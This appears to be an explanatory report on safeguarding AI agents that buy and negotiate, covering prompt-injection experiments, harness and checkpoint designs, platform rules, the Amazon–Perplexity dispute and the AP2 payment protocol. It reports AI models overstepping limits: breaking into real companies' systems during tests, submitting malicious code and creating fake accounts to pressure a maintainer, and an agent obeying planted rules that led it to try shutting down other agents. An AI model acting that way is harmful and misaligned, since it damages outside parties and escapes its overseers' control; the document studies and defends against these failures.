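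Attackers have adapted, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the most effective real attacks as increasingly similar to social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people. A message such as "your finance team has approved the deposit, and we need it today to hold the stock" contains no odd command for a model to spot, and it might be true. To find out, the agent has to ask the finance team, which only helps if somebody there answers in time.

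Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., 2025) tested manipulation in a simulated market where agents bought for 100 customers and sold for 300 businesses. The customers wanted things like a restaurant meal with particular dishes. Their agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid. The researchers set the customers' needs and the businesses' prices, so they could calculate how good each purchase was for the customer.

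Some businesses then tried to manipulate the purchasing agents with false claims of credentials or popularity, alarming claims about competitors, or planted instructions. These tactics did not change the choices of agents running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Only the strongest planted instructions affected agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Planted instructions redirected all payments to the manipulative businesses when agents ran OpenAI's GPT-4o or either of two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b. Agents running the two small models also paid more to businesses that falsely claimed credentials or popularity.

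Developers have since replaced these models, so the results are a poor guide to how the best current agents would perform. The differences between models may matter for longer, because many deployers will choose a small model to save money. Two companies can follow the same guidance on deploying agents and still have very different protection.

The experiment also revealed a bias that nobody had planted. Every model favoured the first proposal it received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. A purchasing agent with this bias would not refuse the deal, since the seller has done nothing wrong, and its user would see an acceptable purchase. A developer can find the bias by running many simulated purchases and can then try to train it away, so for failures of this kind it makes more sense to rely on the developer than on the agent.

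Training is also harder when the other side can change its behaviour. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard mathematical model of a single agent. If the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, a new situation *s′* follows with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the developer trains the agent to earn the most reward over time. When several agents interact, the next situation depends on all their actions, and each agent has its own reward. The developer of the purchasing agent therefore cannot treat the supplier's responses as fixed. The supplier may switch its sales agent to a new model next week, and tactics that worked in training may stop working.

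### Malicious instructions that spread

An attack on one agent becomes a wider problem if that agent passes on the attacker's instructions. Qi and colleagues point out that a prompt injection that makes a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent with tools run code or leak data. Microsoft fixed one such flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak, which researchers disclosed in 2025. A specially written email could exploit it to expose a company's data without anyone clicking on anything.

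Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, showed how often agents may encounter such instructions. A risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam (2026) of the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway found 506 injection attempts in 72 hours, about 2.6% of the posts examined. At that rate, an agent that read 200 posts would encounter about five. The figure counts attempts, not how many agents obeyed. Readers also could not be sure who was behind a post. The security firm Wiz found an exposed database that would have let outsiders post as any agent on the network, and found only about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents.

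Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, found that a planted instruction could copy itself from one agent to the next, even when the agents did not share all their messages. They then labelled each message with its source, so that an agent could tell another agent's output from a user's request. This slowed the spread considerably when combined with other defences. Labelling resembles the rankings that OpenAI and Anthropic now teach their models, and it depends on the labels being correct.

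In a later experiment with real tools, described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave a small group of agents email accounts, a shared chat server and control of their own computers. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, sometimes as attackers. In one case, an outsider persuaded an agent to adopt a set of rules that the outsider could later edit. After the outsider added harmful rules, the agent tried to shut down other agents and also shared the rules with them.

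In another case, an agent noticed that the same person was making the same suspicious request to it and to a second agent. It warned the second agent, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy without being told to. The case for relying on agents depends on interventions like this. But both agents belonged to the same experiment and had a channel for talking to each other. Agents for two competing buyers would usually have no such channel, and each might have instructions to keep its negotiations confidential.

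### Tests that reached real companies

Several incidents in 2026 showed that an agent can badly misjudge whom its actions affect. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

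Meta's and Google's models also entered real companies' systems during tests, as the two developers confirmed to CNN (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026) and The Indian Express (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

A separate incident occurred in July during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports that no harm resulted. It had turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and given it internet access, so an ordinary deployer's agent would have faced more obstacles.

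The institute then replayed the scenario to find out what had gone wrong. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Apparently the model could answer correctly about harm to an outsider without acting on that answer while it had a task to finish. Developers' rules about treating other parties considerately depend on models both identifying such harm and avoiding it during a task.

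Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same replays, which suggests that a developer can improve this behaviour. They also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real deals.

In all these cases, the model's own judgement failed to prevent the intrusion, and the developers and the institute investigated and disclosed what had happened. They had records of what the models did, and the institute could also run the scenario again. An affected company would have no such records and no way to rerun the scenario. It might see a strange login or unwelcome code without knowing that an AI model was responsible or whose model it was.

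### What a developer can see and shut off

If the sales agent runs on another company's model, a developer cannot see that agent's instructions or the reasoning behind its offers, even when the whole negotiation passes through the developer's servers. The developer may also be unable to tell whether an agent or a person wrote the other side's messages. Anthropic may see less when a deployer uses Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google.

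A developer with many customers has an advantage over any single buyer. If a supplier tried the same trick on fifty buyers and thirty of them used the same developer's model, the developer could notice the repetition, much as a marketplace could. But it would have to search its customers' business negotiations for patterns, and many customers would object. Some pay for arrangements under which the developer does not keep their data.

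Anthropic used this wider view in September 2025, when it noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. No single victim could have cut off the attackers' access to Claude. But ten days is longer than the whole negotiation over the servers, so a developer working at that pace would do more to protect later buyers than to stop the first bad deal.

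To suspend an agent, its developer has to act through the customer's account or its own servers. It cannot just send the agent a message, because Anthropic tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. That suspicion is sensible, since otherwise a supplier could halt a rival's agent by pretending to be its developer. If a pause request does come from Anthropic, Claude should comply even if it disagrees.

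Suspending an account is also a blunt measure. If the developer cut off the supplier on the third day of the negotiation, the sales agent would stop replying, and the buyer might not learn why. Other buyers with legitimate orders in progress would lose their seller too. Deals that had already closed would stand. The supplier could also move its sales agent to another developer's model, since no general rule requires developers to tell each other whom they have suspended.

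When a company downloads a model and runs it itself, the developer cannot suspend it. The company can also weaken the model's safeguards by retraining it, perhaps without meaning to. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which further training on about ten harmless examples reduced the effect of safety training by more than 30%.

### Whether safety belongs in the software around the model

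Ng and colleagues use findings like this to argue that developers and researchers put too much trust in training. They want safety to come from the harness, the software that connects a model to the outside world. The harness should block dangerous actions, for instance by requiring a person's approval first. It should also count a task as complete only when there is evidence that the agent did it properly.

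A separate program can check hard evidence, whereas soft evidence depends on trusting the model's own account. If an agent reports that it has fixed a software bug, its explanation is soft evidence and a fresh run of the tests is hard evidence. The harness records each event with a hash, a short code calculated from the event and the previous hash: *h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁). If someone later alters an event, the hashes from that event onward no longer match.

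This design would probably have prevented the mistake in the server purchase. The harness could refuse to release a payment unless the record contained a lookup of the spending limit from the last few seconds. The lookup would return $10,000, and the payment would fail. However good its judgement, the purchasing agent could not have known the new limit without looking it up. Reid and colleagues add that language models can lose track of a task over long exchanges, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's memory of a limit it read several days earlier.

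Ng and colleagues support their argument with a survey of 52 publicly reported safety incidents involving AI agents and language models between March 2016 and January 2026. They judged that a working harness could have fully prevented 40 of them and limited the damage in another 11. They attributed only one mainly to the model's own goals, and it involved CICERO, Meta's AI for the negotiation game Diplomacy. These figures are judgements made in hindsight about safeguards that did not exist at the time, and a rule that would have stopped a known accident is much easier to design than one that will stop the next. The researchers present the survey as evidence of a pattern and do not claim to have proved what caused each incident.

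They also examined 12 agent systems and found that only two, GitHub's coding agent and a research benchmark, documented a check that withholds acceptance until the evidence is available. Most of the others recorded useful evidence, such as changes to files, but left users to check it. Several of those systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, come from the companies that train the models. A developer that takes responsibility for its agents could therefore improve the harness as well as the training.

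One objection is that no program can certify that an agent did well at an open-ended task such as negotiation. Ng and colleagues reply that the harness needs to check only actions with consequences, such as sending a message or making a payment, and can refer doubtful ones to a person. This works for a payment above a limit, but less well for a sentence that reveals the firm's maximum price during a negotiation, because a program would have to interpret the sentence to detect the harm. To prevent such disclosures, the firm needs either a well-trained agent or a second model to check the messages, and the second model also depends on its training.

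Another objection is that a sufficiently capable model might get around external limits, which would make its training the more important protection. Ng and colleagues answer that such a model could also deceive its developers during training and testing, so the developers would still need outside checks. The 2026 testing incidents support both sides. In Anthropic's four cases, the barrier around the models failed first because somebody had misconfigured it. Only the models' judgement then protected the outside companies, and it failed too.

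The harness has a further limit when two companies trade, because it needs something reliable to check an agent's claim against. The buying firm has its own record of the spending limit, but only the supplier has a record of the supplier's stock. If the sales agent claims to have forty servers ready to ship, the buyer's harness can store the claim but cannot verify it.

Ng and colleagues also offer a formal argument that several safeguards can work together without interfering. The argument assumes that each safeguard watches different events. Proving this is harder when safeguards watch the same events, and in the general case the work grows exponentially. In the server purchase, both companies' safeguards would watch the same offers and acceptances, and neither company would know the rules the other's safeguards applied. The buyer's harness might hold an acceptance for a person's approval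 while the supplier's harness treated the delay as a refusal and sold the servers to someone else.

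## The case for policing by the platform where agents meet

A marketplace operator could keep the two companies' safeguards from working against each other. For example, it could require every seller to hold an offer open for 24 hours while the buyer's staff review it. The supplier's software would then not treat a delay as a refusal. The buyer could ask for such a rule, but it couldn't impose one on the supplier.

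The case for the platform is that its operator is the only party that can both see what the two agents send through its channels and enforce rules on both companies, which accepted its terms in order to trade there. If a supplier breaks those terms, the operator can hold its orders or suspend its agent, even if the supplier has switched to another developer's model.

Competition is another reason for common rules. Reid and colleagues point out that voluntary restraint works badly when agents share a limited resource, because a company that tells its agents to hold back loses out to companies that don't. They cite GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents drew on a renewable resource such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, the agents quickly used it up in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. On a marketplace, purchasing agents might overload the system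 by each requesting hundreds of quotes. A buyer gains nothing by being the only one to request fewer, but the operator can set a quota for everybody.

Reid and colleagues divide a platform's controls into an agreement layer, which binds the companies, and an infrastructure layer, which is the software their agents have to use.

### What the participating companies agree to

Standards of conduct mainly address deceptive bargaining. The marketplace's terms could forbid agents to invent rival bidders, so that companies would know what to test for and an arbitrator would have a rule to apply. But a supplier can sincerely promise fair dealing and still send an agent that bluffs, because the agent works out its tactics during the negotiation. The agent also faces no real consequences for breaking a rule, unlike an employee who might lose their job. The companies therefore have to pay for testing,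 and the operator for investigating complaints.

The agreement can also define important terms. A shared definition of "power consumption" would probably have prevented the undersized circuit in the data-centre example. But companies with different internal systems would have to negotiate each definition, and they would still misunderstand terms nobody had thought to define.

Requiring companies to share incidents helps with failures that spread. A company whose agent has picked up malicious instructions may notice only one odd request to an outside service. Unless it tells the other companies, each may have to discover the attack separately. Reid and colleagues also recommend that participants agree in advance how to respond together to a data leak. But companies have to admit failures to customers and competitors, so some may report late or leave out embarrassing details.

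Dispute clauses matter most when each company can truthfully say that its agent did what it was told. A clause can name an arbitrator, specify what counts as evidence and allow a period for cancelling large orders. The firm that bought the servers could then produce the record of its corrected spending limit and ask to cancel. The supplier might fairly object that it was paying for the buyer's mistake. Arbitration also happens at human speed, so it suits one server order better than thousands of small trades.

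Reid and colleagues also propose that participants test their agents together in a shared trial environment. This can reveal problems that a company would miss by testing its agent alone, such as a planted instruction that passes from one agent to the next. Companies may be reluctant to take part because competitors could learn how their agents bargain. The tests also become less informative whenever someone joins the platform or installs a new model.

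### What the platform's software can enforce

The platform can reject any message that lacks a price, a quantity or a delivery date. Enforced formats reduce misunderstandings, but they remove some of the flexibility that makes language models useful in negotiation. They also don't guarantee that the agents mean the same thing. Both agents might fill in a "deadline" field in the correct format while one means the day the servers leave the warehouse and the other means the day they arrive.

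An operator can also restrict agents to channels it monitors and label each piece of text with its origin. If an agent turns out to have spread malicious instructions, the operator can trace them to their source and find the other agents that received them. But the companies lose some confidentiality. A supplier may not want the operator to read its negotiations, especially if the operator sells servers too.

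An agent can make a claim verifiable without revealing all the information behind it. For example, the sales agent might present a cryptographic certificate that the supplier has at least forty servers in stock, without disclosing its full inventory. The buyer's software could check the certificate, whereas it could only store an ordinary claim. Somebody still has to count the servers and issue the certificate, and the buyer has to trust that count.

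Reputation systems record how an agent has behaved and show the record to companies that might deal with it. They discourage deception only if an agent with a bad record can't return under a new name. The platform's operator could attach the record to a verified company instead, but honest newcomers would still start at a disadvantage. An agent could also build up trust over many deals and then cheat when the stakes are highest, which Reid and colleagues call last-mile betrayal. Even an honest supplier's record may be a poor guide to its agent's future behaviour if the supplier has just replaced the model.

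To catch unauthorised deals and misunderstandings, the platform can require both agents to confirm the terms in a fixed format before a deal becomes binding. This adds only a short step and gives people a summary to read instead of several days of messages. In the server purchase, though, the two confirmations would have matched because the agents had agreed on the price. Confirmation would have helped only if the buying firm's software had checked the price against the new limit, or if the manager had read the summary in time.

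A clearance period gives the manager that time by delaying when the order takes effect. But every honest buyer waits longer too, and the supplier has to reserve stock for orders that may never go through. Some buyers might place an order, look for a lower price during the clearance period and then cancel. An operator could limit this by applying the delay only to large orders or by charging for cancellations.

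By monitoring all agents, the operator can detect harms that are invisible in any single deal, such as prices that rise together or thousands of buyers switching supplier at once. It can then slow or pause trading. This monitoring requires a lot of data from participants, and a false alarm can stop legitimate business. When automatic limits protect a shared resource, Reid and colleagues want the trigger conditions kept secret so that agents cannot game them. But secrecy makes it hard for a suspended company to tell whether the operator has treated it fairly.

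### A checkpoint for agents from several developers

Several of these controls require software that can stop an action before it takes effect. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way to do this for agents built by different developers. In one example, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses the data in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each step looks ordinary, but together they leak salary information.

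OpenAgentFlow intercepts an action after the agent has chosen it and before anything happens. The agent might be about to click a button, call another program or use a tool. The system translates all of these into a record with the same nine fields:

*e* = ⟨*s*, *a*, *c*, *τ*, *o*, *p*, *π*, *m*, *t*⟩

The fields give the session (*s*), the agent (*a*), the channel it is using (*c*), the type of action (*τ*), the target (*o*), the content (*p*), where that content came from (*π*), other context (*m*) and the time (*t*). For the sales agent's email, the target would be the mail program and the content the message with the report. Because every action has the same form, one rule can cover all the agents, and an administrator can add a rule without changing any agent.

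The checkpoint keeps its own record of sensitive values. If one agent looks up a phone number, the checkpoint can detect the number when another agent tries to send it elsewhere. It does not rely on an agent's account of where a value came from, so an agent cannot get a private number through by labelling it public.

Each action passes through up to four stages. The system applies explicit rules, then searches the content for protected values. If the action is still unclear, software assesses its meaning, and the remaining cases go to a final review. The system can allow an action, block it, rewrite it or escalate it. In 99% of cases, each of the first two stages took less than half a millisecond.

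| Test | Cases | Correct decisions | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' main test set | 300 | 94.00% | 95.35% | 7.81% |
| A wider set of threats | 200 | 95.50% | 96.08% | 6.38% |
| AgentDojo-Traj, a public benchmark | 1,220 | 97.62% | 96.59% | 1.96% |
| Agents operating an emulated Android phone | 98 | 90.82% | 82.50% | 3.45% |

On the main test set, the first two stages of OpenAgentFlow, which use simple rules, got 93.33% of cases right on their own. A competing system, AgentSpec, got 93.00% right when the researchers gave it the session history. This suggests that the main advantage comes from access to a record of what all the agents have done, which any well-placed checkpoint could have, rather than from the details of OpenAgentFlow.

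The public benchmark gives better evidence for the staged design. When the researchers had a language model judge every action directly, it caught 98.58% of the unsafe ones but also stopped 11.41% of the safe ones. OpenAgentFlow used the same model only for the final review and stopped 1.96% of the safe actions. At the same error rates, a marketplace handling 10,000 legitimate orders a day would wrongly stop about 200 with OpenAgentFlow and more than 1,100 with the model alone.

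The phone test was less encouraging, as the system let through roughly one unsafe action in six. Some agents had also drifted from their assigned tasks. When Chen and colleagues took account of what the agents had actually done, the share of correct decisions rose to 92.86%. They also added new rules after deployment, and the system handled 27 of 30 such cases correctly.

OpenAgentFlow cannot stop an action that bypasses the checkpoint. It can miss a disguised sensitive value, and it cannot take a user's intent into account unless the policy includes that information. The tests used a single user's or company's environment, where the owner wants the checkpoint to work. On a marketplace, a supplier might deliberately route some of its agent's actions around the checkpoint.

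A marketplace's checkpoint would need the buying firm's spending limit to stop the mistaken server order. Sharing that limit would reveal the firm's maximum price to an operator that may earn a commission on the sale. A rule against leaking data also would not catch a sales agent that lies about its stock.

### Markets designed for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a "sandbox economy" in which agents trade with one another. They classify such economies by whether people designed them deliberately and by how easily their effects spread to the human economy. They expect current trends to produce an unplanned agent economy with few barriers between it and the human one, so a crash among agents could also hurt people. They would rather people designed these markets in advance.

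Tomašev and colleagues propose using auctions when agents compete for scarce resources. If each user's agent began with the same amount of virtual currency, a rich user could not simply outbid everyone else. They also discuss directing agent markets towards shared goals, and the identity and accountability systems that a trustworthy market would need.

A follow-up, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), makes a safety argument for such markets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that human-level general capabilities might first appear in a group of specialised agents working together, not in a single system. If so, testing each agent separately could miss the danger. They propose that agents trade inside closed or partly closed markets with transaction rules, auditable records, reputation systems and human oversight.

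These controls resemble Reid and colleagues' infrastructure layer but add a boundary around the market. A fully closed market could not deliver any servers. In a partly closed one, the agents might negotiate freely while a person approved any order that committed real money. This would limit the damage from a bad negotiation, but the approvals would slow trade and someone would have to manage them. Both papers offer designs rather than results from a working market, so they don't show whether companies would accept these restrictions when they could trade elsewhere with fewer.

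### Amazon and other companies' shopping agents

A platform operator that controls which agents can enter can also use that control to keep out competitors. Amazon is suspected of this in its dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. The dispute is about one company's agent entering a store rather than two agents negotiating, but it raises the question of how far an operator may decide which agents to admit.

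SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Amazon had asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents in Amazon's store about a year before suing the company. Perplexity agreed, but started again when it released Comet. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant.

Amazon (2025) argued in a cease-and-desist letter that Perplexity was concealing its agents, violating the store's Conditions of Use and harming customers. Amazon said it had spent billions of dollars on a shopping experience that helps people find suitable products. When it sued in November 2025, it also alleged that Perplexity had put customers' data at risk. According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity replied that an agent has the same permissions as its user.

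The lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought the access was probably unlawful because Amazon had not authorised it, regardless of what its customers had allowed.

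Perplexity appealed, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others supported it in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the court reasoned that the user accesses Amazon's site with the help of Perplexity's tool, so Perplexity itself probably does not access it. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected a further request from Amazon on 10 September and left the ruling in place.

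This makes it harder for a platform to use hacking law against an agent that acts for a logged-in customer. But the court ruled only on a temporary ban, and a platform can still rely on its contract terms and block agents by technical means. Amazon soon used both. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Both moves relied on contract law rather than hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

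Some of Amazon's objections to Muse concern safety. Amazon says the agent does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them. Both accounts could be true, because Muse could store passwords on Meta's systems while keeping them hidden from its model. An independent security review could examine that arrangement.

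Amazon's other objections are commercial. It complains that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the block as part of a wider fight over who will control the customer relationship when agents do the buying. SiliconANGLE suggested that Amazon also stood to lose advertising income, because people who shop through an agent don't see the ads.

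Amazon also has its own assistant to promote. In May 2026 it put Alexa for Shopping into its search bar by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). It has also tested Buy for Me, an agent that buys from other retailers, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*. Amazon's spokesperson told Bloomberg that outside agents should respect a business's decision on whether to take part, and compared them to food delivery apps that take orders for restaurants. If Amazon holds itself to that principle, retailers should be able to keep Buy for Me out of their stores too.

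None of this proves that Amazon's safety concerns are a pretext. A store can reasonably want to know when software is logging in as a customer, and PYMNTS reports that Amazon has signalled it is open to working with outside agents. It is less clear whether an agent could gain entry by meeting the safety requirements. Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from Muse entirely, and Amazon's spokesperson claimed a right to refuse agents that would apply even to safe ones. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents.

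An operator could make its safety rules more credible by publishing its entry requirements, applying them to its own agents and letting an outside reviewer hear appeals. Otherwise, developers have a reason to hide their agents from the platform, because the operator could use the same identifiers to stop dangerous agents and to exclude competitors.

### Deals outside the platform

A platform cannot apply its rules for agents to one that it mistakes for a person. It also loses control if the sales agent draws the purchasing agent to another site. The marketplace can remove links from messages, but the buying firm is better placed to prevent the move. The firm can limit its agent to approved services and, as Reid and colleagues recommend, have it treat a link from another agent as information rather than an instruction. It can also hire testers who try to lure the agent away. These precautions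 make the agent less useful because it can no longer follow a link to a new supplier with a better offer.

Suspending a dishonest supplier may only send it to another marketplace, where buyers cannot see its record. Shared identities would help, but the large technology companies may adopt different standards for them. Reid and colleagues note that no institution is clearly responsible for making the different identity systems work together. Until one is, each operator can protect only its own customers.

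On the open internet, agents can still agree to follow common standards without a single operator. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance. An agent looks for others that use the same standard, checks that they do, and relies on shared services such as identity registries. Project NANDA at MIT is building such a registry, run by many institutions, with reputation signals such as accuracy and the number of past incidents. But the signals come from agents' reports about one another, so a group of agents could praise its own members or invent complaints about a competitor, and no operator is responsible for correcting the scores.

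Agents are also starting to build the services that other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute research on the tools that agents reach through MCP servers, which found that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Suppose the purchasing agent finds a product-comparison tool in an open directory, and the tool secretly favours one supplier. The buying firm could stop using the tool once it discovered the bias, but no review board could remove it from the directory, and other companies' agents would keep using it.

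## The case for writing the checks into the protocol

A company whose agent picks tools and suppliers from an open directory has no marketplace operator to protect it. The protocol the agents share could provide some protection instead. If its rules specify who must verify what before an order or payment becomes binding, neither the company nor the supplier has to trust the other's agent. A supplier that gets an order from an unknown agent would check the agent's proof of authority and reject the order if the proof failed.

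Card terminals work similarly. A shop may know nothing about a customer, but the terminal and the bank run fixed checks before the customer leaves with the goods. The most detailed plan for doing this with agents is AP2, the payment protocol Google announced in September 2025.

### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles, which fit the server purchase as follows.

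| Role | In the server purchase | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The purchasing agent | Assemble the order and present proof that the user authorised it |
| Trusted surface | A secure screen, such as a banking app | Show the user what they are approving and sign it only with their consent |
| Credential provider | The firm's digital wallet | Check that the agent may make this payment before releasing a payment token |
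| Merchant | The supplier | Check that the agent may buy these items |
| Merchant payment processor | The supplier's payment company | Check that the token is valid for this order |

The proof consists of mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised the agent to do. The checkout mandate covers the items and goes to the supplier. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. The payment companies therefore don't need to see what the firm is buying.

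The two mandates have to refer to the same order. The supplier signs the order *c*, and both mandates include its hash, *H*(*c*). If anyone changes the price by a dollar, the hash of the new order won't match the one in the mandates.

In AP2's direct mode, the user sees and approves the final order. In its autonomous mode, the user signs "open" mandates that set limits, then leaves before there is an order to approve. Once the agent has an order within those limits, it signs "closed" mandates for it with its own cryptographic key and presents both sets. The open mandates name the agent's key, so another agent that stole them could not use them.

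### An autonomous purchase, step by step

Suppose the IT manager wants four servers, would accept either of two models and will be away while the agent shops.

1. The purchasing agent drafts the open mandates. They allow four servers of either model, from any of three suppliers, on the company card, for at most $20,000, and they have an expiry date.
2. The trusted surface shows these limits to the manager, who approves them with a fingerprint. The surface then signs the mandates.
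3. The agent bargains with a supplier's sales agent, and the supplier signs an order for four servers at $18,500.
4. The purchasing agent signs closed mandates for that order.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, which compares the price, payee and card with the manager's limits and releases a token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the supplier, which checks the hash and the items and then starts the payment.
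7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The processor and the supplier each return a signed receipt.

The next table shows who has to catch the main faults under AP2's rules.

| Fault | Who must reject it | How they can tell |
|---|---|---|
| The price is $21,500 | Credential provider, and the network if it takes part | The amount exceeds the signed maximum |
| The seller is not one of the three suppliers | The seller, and separately the credential provider | The name is missing from the signed lists |
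| The order includes a fifth server | Supplier | The items do not match the checkout mandate |
| The supplier changed the order after the agent signed | Supplier | The hash does not match the latest order |
| Someone uses the payment approval for a different order | Payment processor | The token belongs to another order |
| A different agent presents the manager's mandates | Whoever receives them | The signature does not match the key in the mandate |
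| The mandate contains a kind of limit the software does not recognise | Whoever receives it | Unknown limits count as failures |

Some of these failures end the purchase, but an unrecognised limit doesn't have to. The supplier or credential provider can return an error that brings the manager back to approve the final order in person.

In the item check, the software must assign every unit in the order to an entry on the manager's list that allows that product, and it must fill every entry exactly. Each entry *i* has a required quantity *q*ᵢ and a set of acceptable products, and the order contains *c*ⱼ units of each product *j*. AP2 suggests a maximum-flow calculation, a standard way of solving such matching problems. The order passes only if the maximum flow equals both Σ*q*ᵢ and Σ*c*ⱼ. If the list asks for four servers, an order for four of an approved model passes, but the same order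 with an unrequested support contract fails.

Two of these safeguards could fail to stop a dishonest supplier. Only the supplier has to compare the items with the checkout mandate, and it might want to sell the fifth server. The credential provider would not notice the extra server as long as the total stayed below $20,000. The firm would have signed evidence for a later dispute, but no independent party would have stopped the sale.

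The other weak point is that an agent could use one mandate for two orders. Under AP2, the shopping agent is not supposed to do this, and the credential provider, network and payment processor "may" reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. If the agent's software is faulty, the buyer depends on one of these companies choosing to check.

AP2 also might not have caught the original mistake in the server purchase, because a mandate signed before the manager lowered the limit would still allow $20,000. AP2's rules call for checking an order against the signed limits, but they do not require the supplier or the credential provider to ask whether the manager has since changed those limits.

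An expiry date can help. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, and a one-day mandate would have sent the agent back to the manager before the deal closed. But the manager would have to renew the mandate every day of the negotiation. For a purchase this large, it seems simpler to use direct mode and have the manager approve the final order.

### Why the checks run in ordinary code

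AP2 requires every check to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. This applies even if the supplier uses a language model to negotiate. AP2 treats every agent and language model as a potential attacker because it assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection.

For example, a purchasing agent might tell the sales agent that head office has approved an exception to the limit. A language model could accept this claim, but a program that compares 2,150,000 cents with a maximum of 2,000,000 will reject the payment regardless of the message. The trusted surface can't use a language model, because a manipulated model might show the manager one order and obtain a signature for another.

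Ng and colleagues' harness also puts fixed checks around a model, but the company that runs the agent controls the harness, and a supplier cannot inspect it. Under AP2, the supplier and the payment companies run their own checks, so they can still refuse the order if the buyer's software is badly configured.

Fixed checks only work if everyone's program interprets the mandate the same way. The documentation for version 0.2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but its example sets the maximum at 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer following the definition would read a limit of 20,000 as $200, while one following the example would read it as $20,000. Shared test cases would probably reveal this inconsistency, and it is easy to correct in an early version.

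### What AP2 leaves to others

AP2 secures the checkout and payment but does not govern the bargaining that comes before them. For instance, it has no rule against a sales agent inventing a rival bidder. It also leaves the agent to work out what the user wants.

Version 0.2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another either, though AP2's documentation describes this as possible in principle. If the purchasing agent used a specialist agent to find servers, it would have no standard way to pass on part of its authority, such as permission to spend $5,000 on one component. The specialist could search, but the original agent would have to sign for the purchase. AP2 therefore does little for chains of agents like the one in the data-centre example, where company X's agent relied on Y's and Y's relied on Z's.

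Disputes are mostly out of scope too. The mandates and receipts can show what the user approved and what each company saw, but AP2 does not set out how to conduct a dispute, how long to keep the records or how to retrieve them. The checkout mandate may be available only from the agent or the supplier. AP2 says an automatic way to request it would be very useful, but leaves this for later. The payment networks decide who bears the loss.

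A company in any role may also delegate its responsibilities. A small supplier could pay its payment processor to check the mandates, and the processor would have to follow the rules that apply to the supplier. This makes AP2 easier to adopt, because few small suppliers can write cryptographic software. But delegation can reduce the number of independent checks. One company may play all five roles, in which case a single error in its software could defeat every check.

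### Identity and authority in A2A

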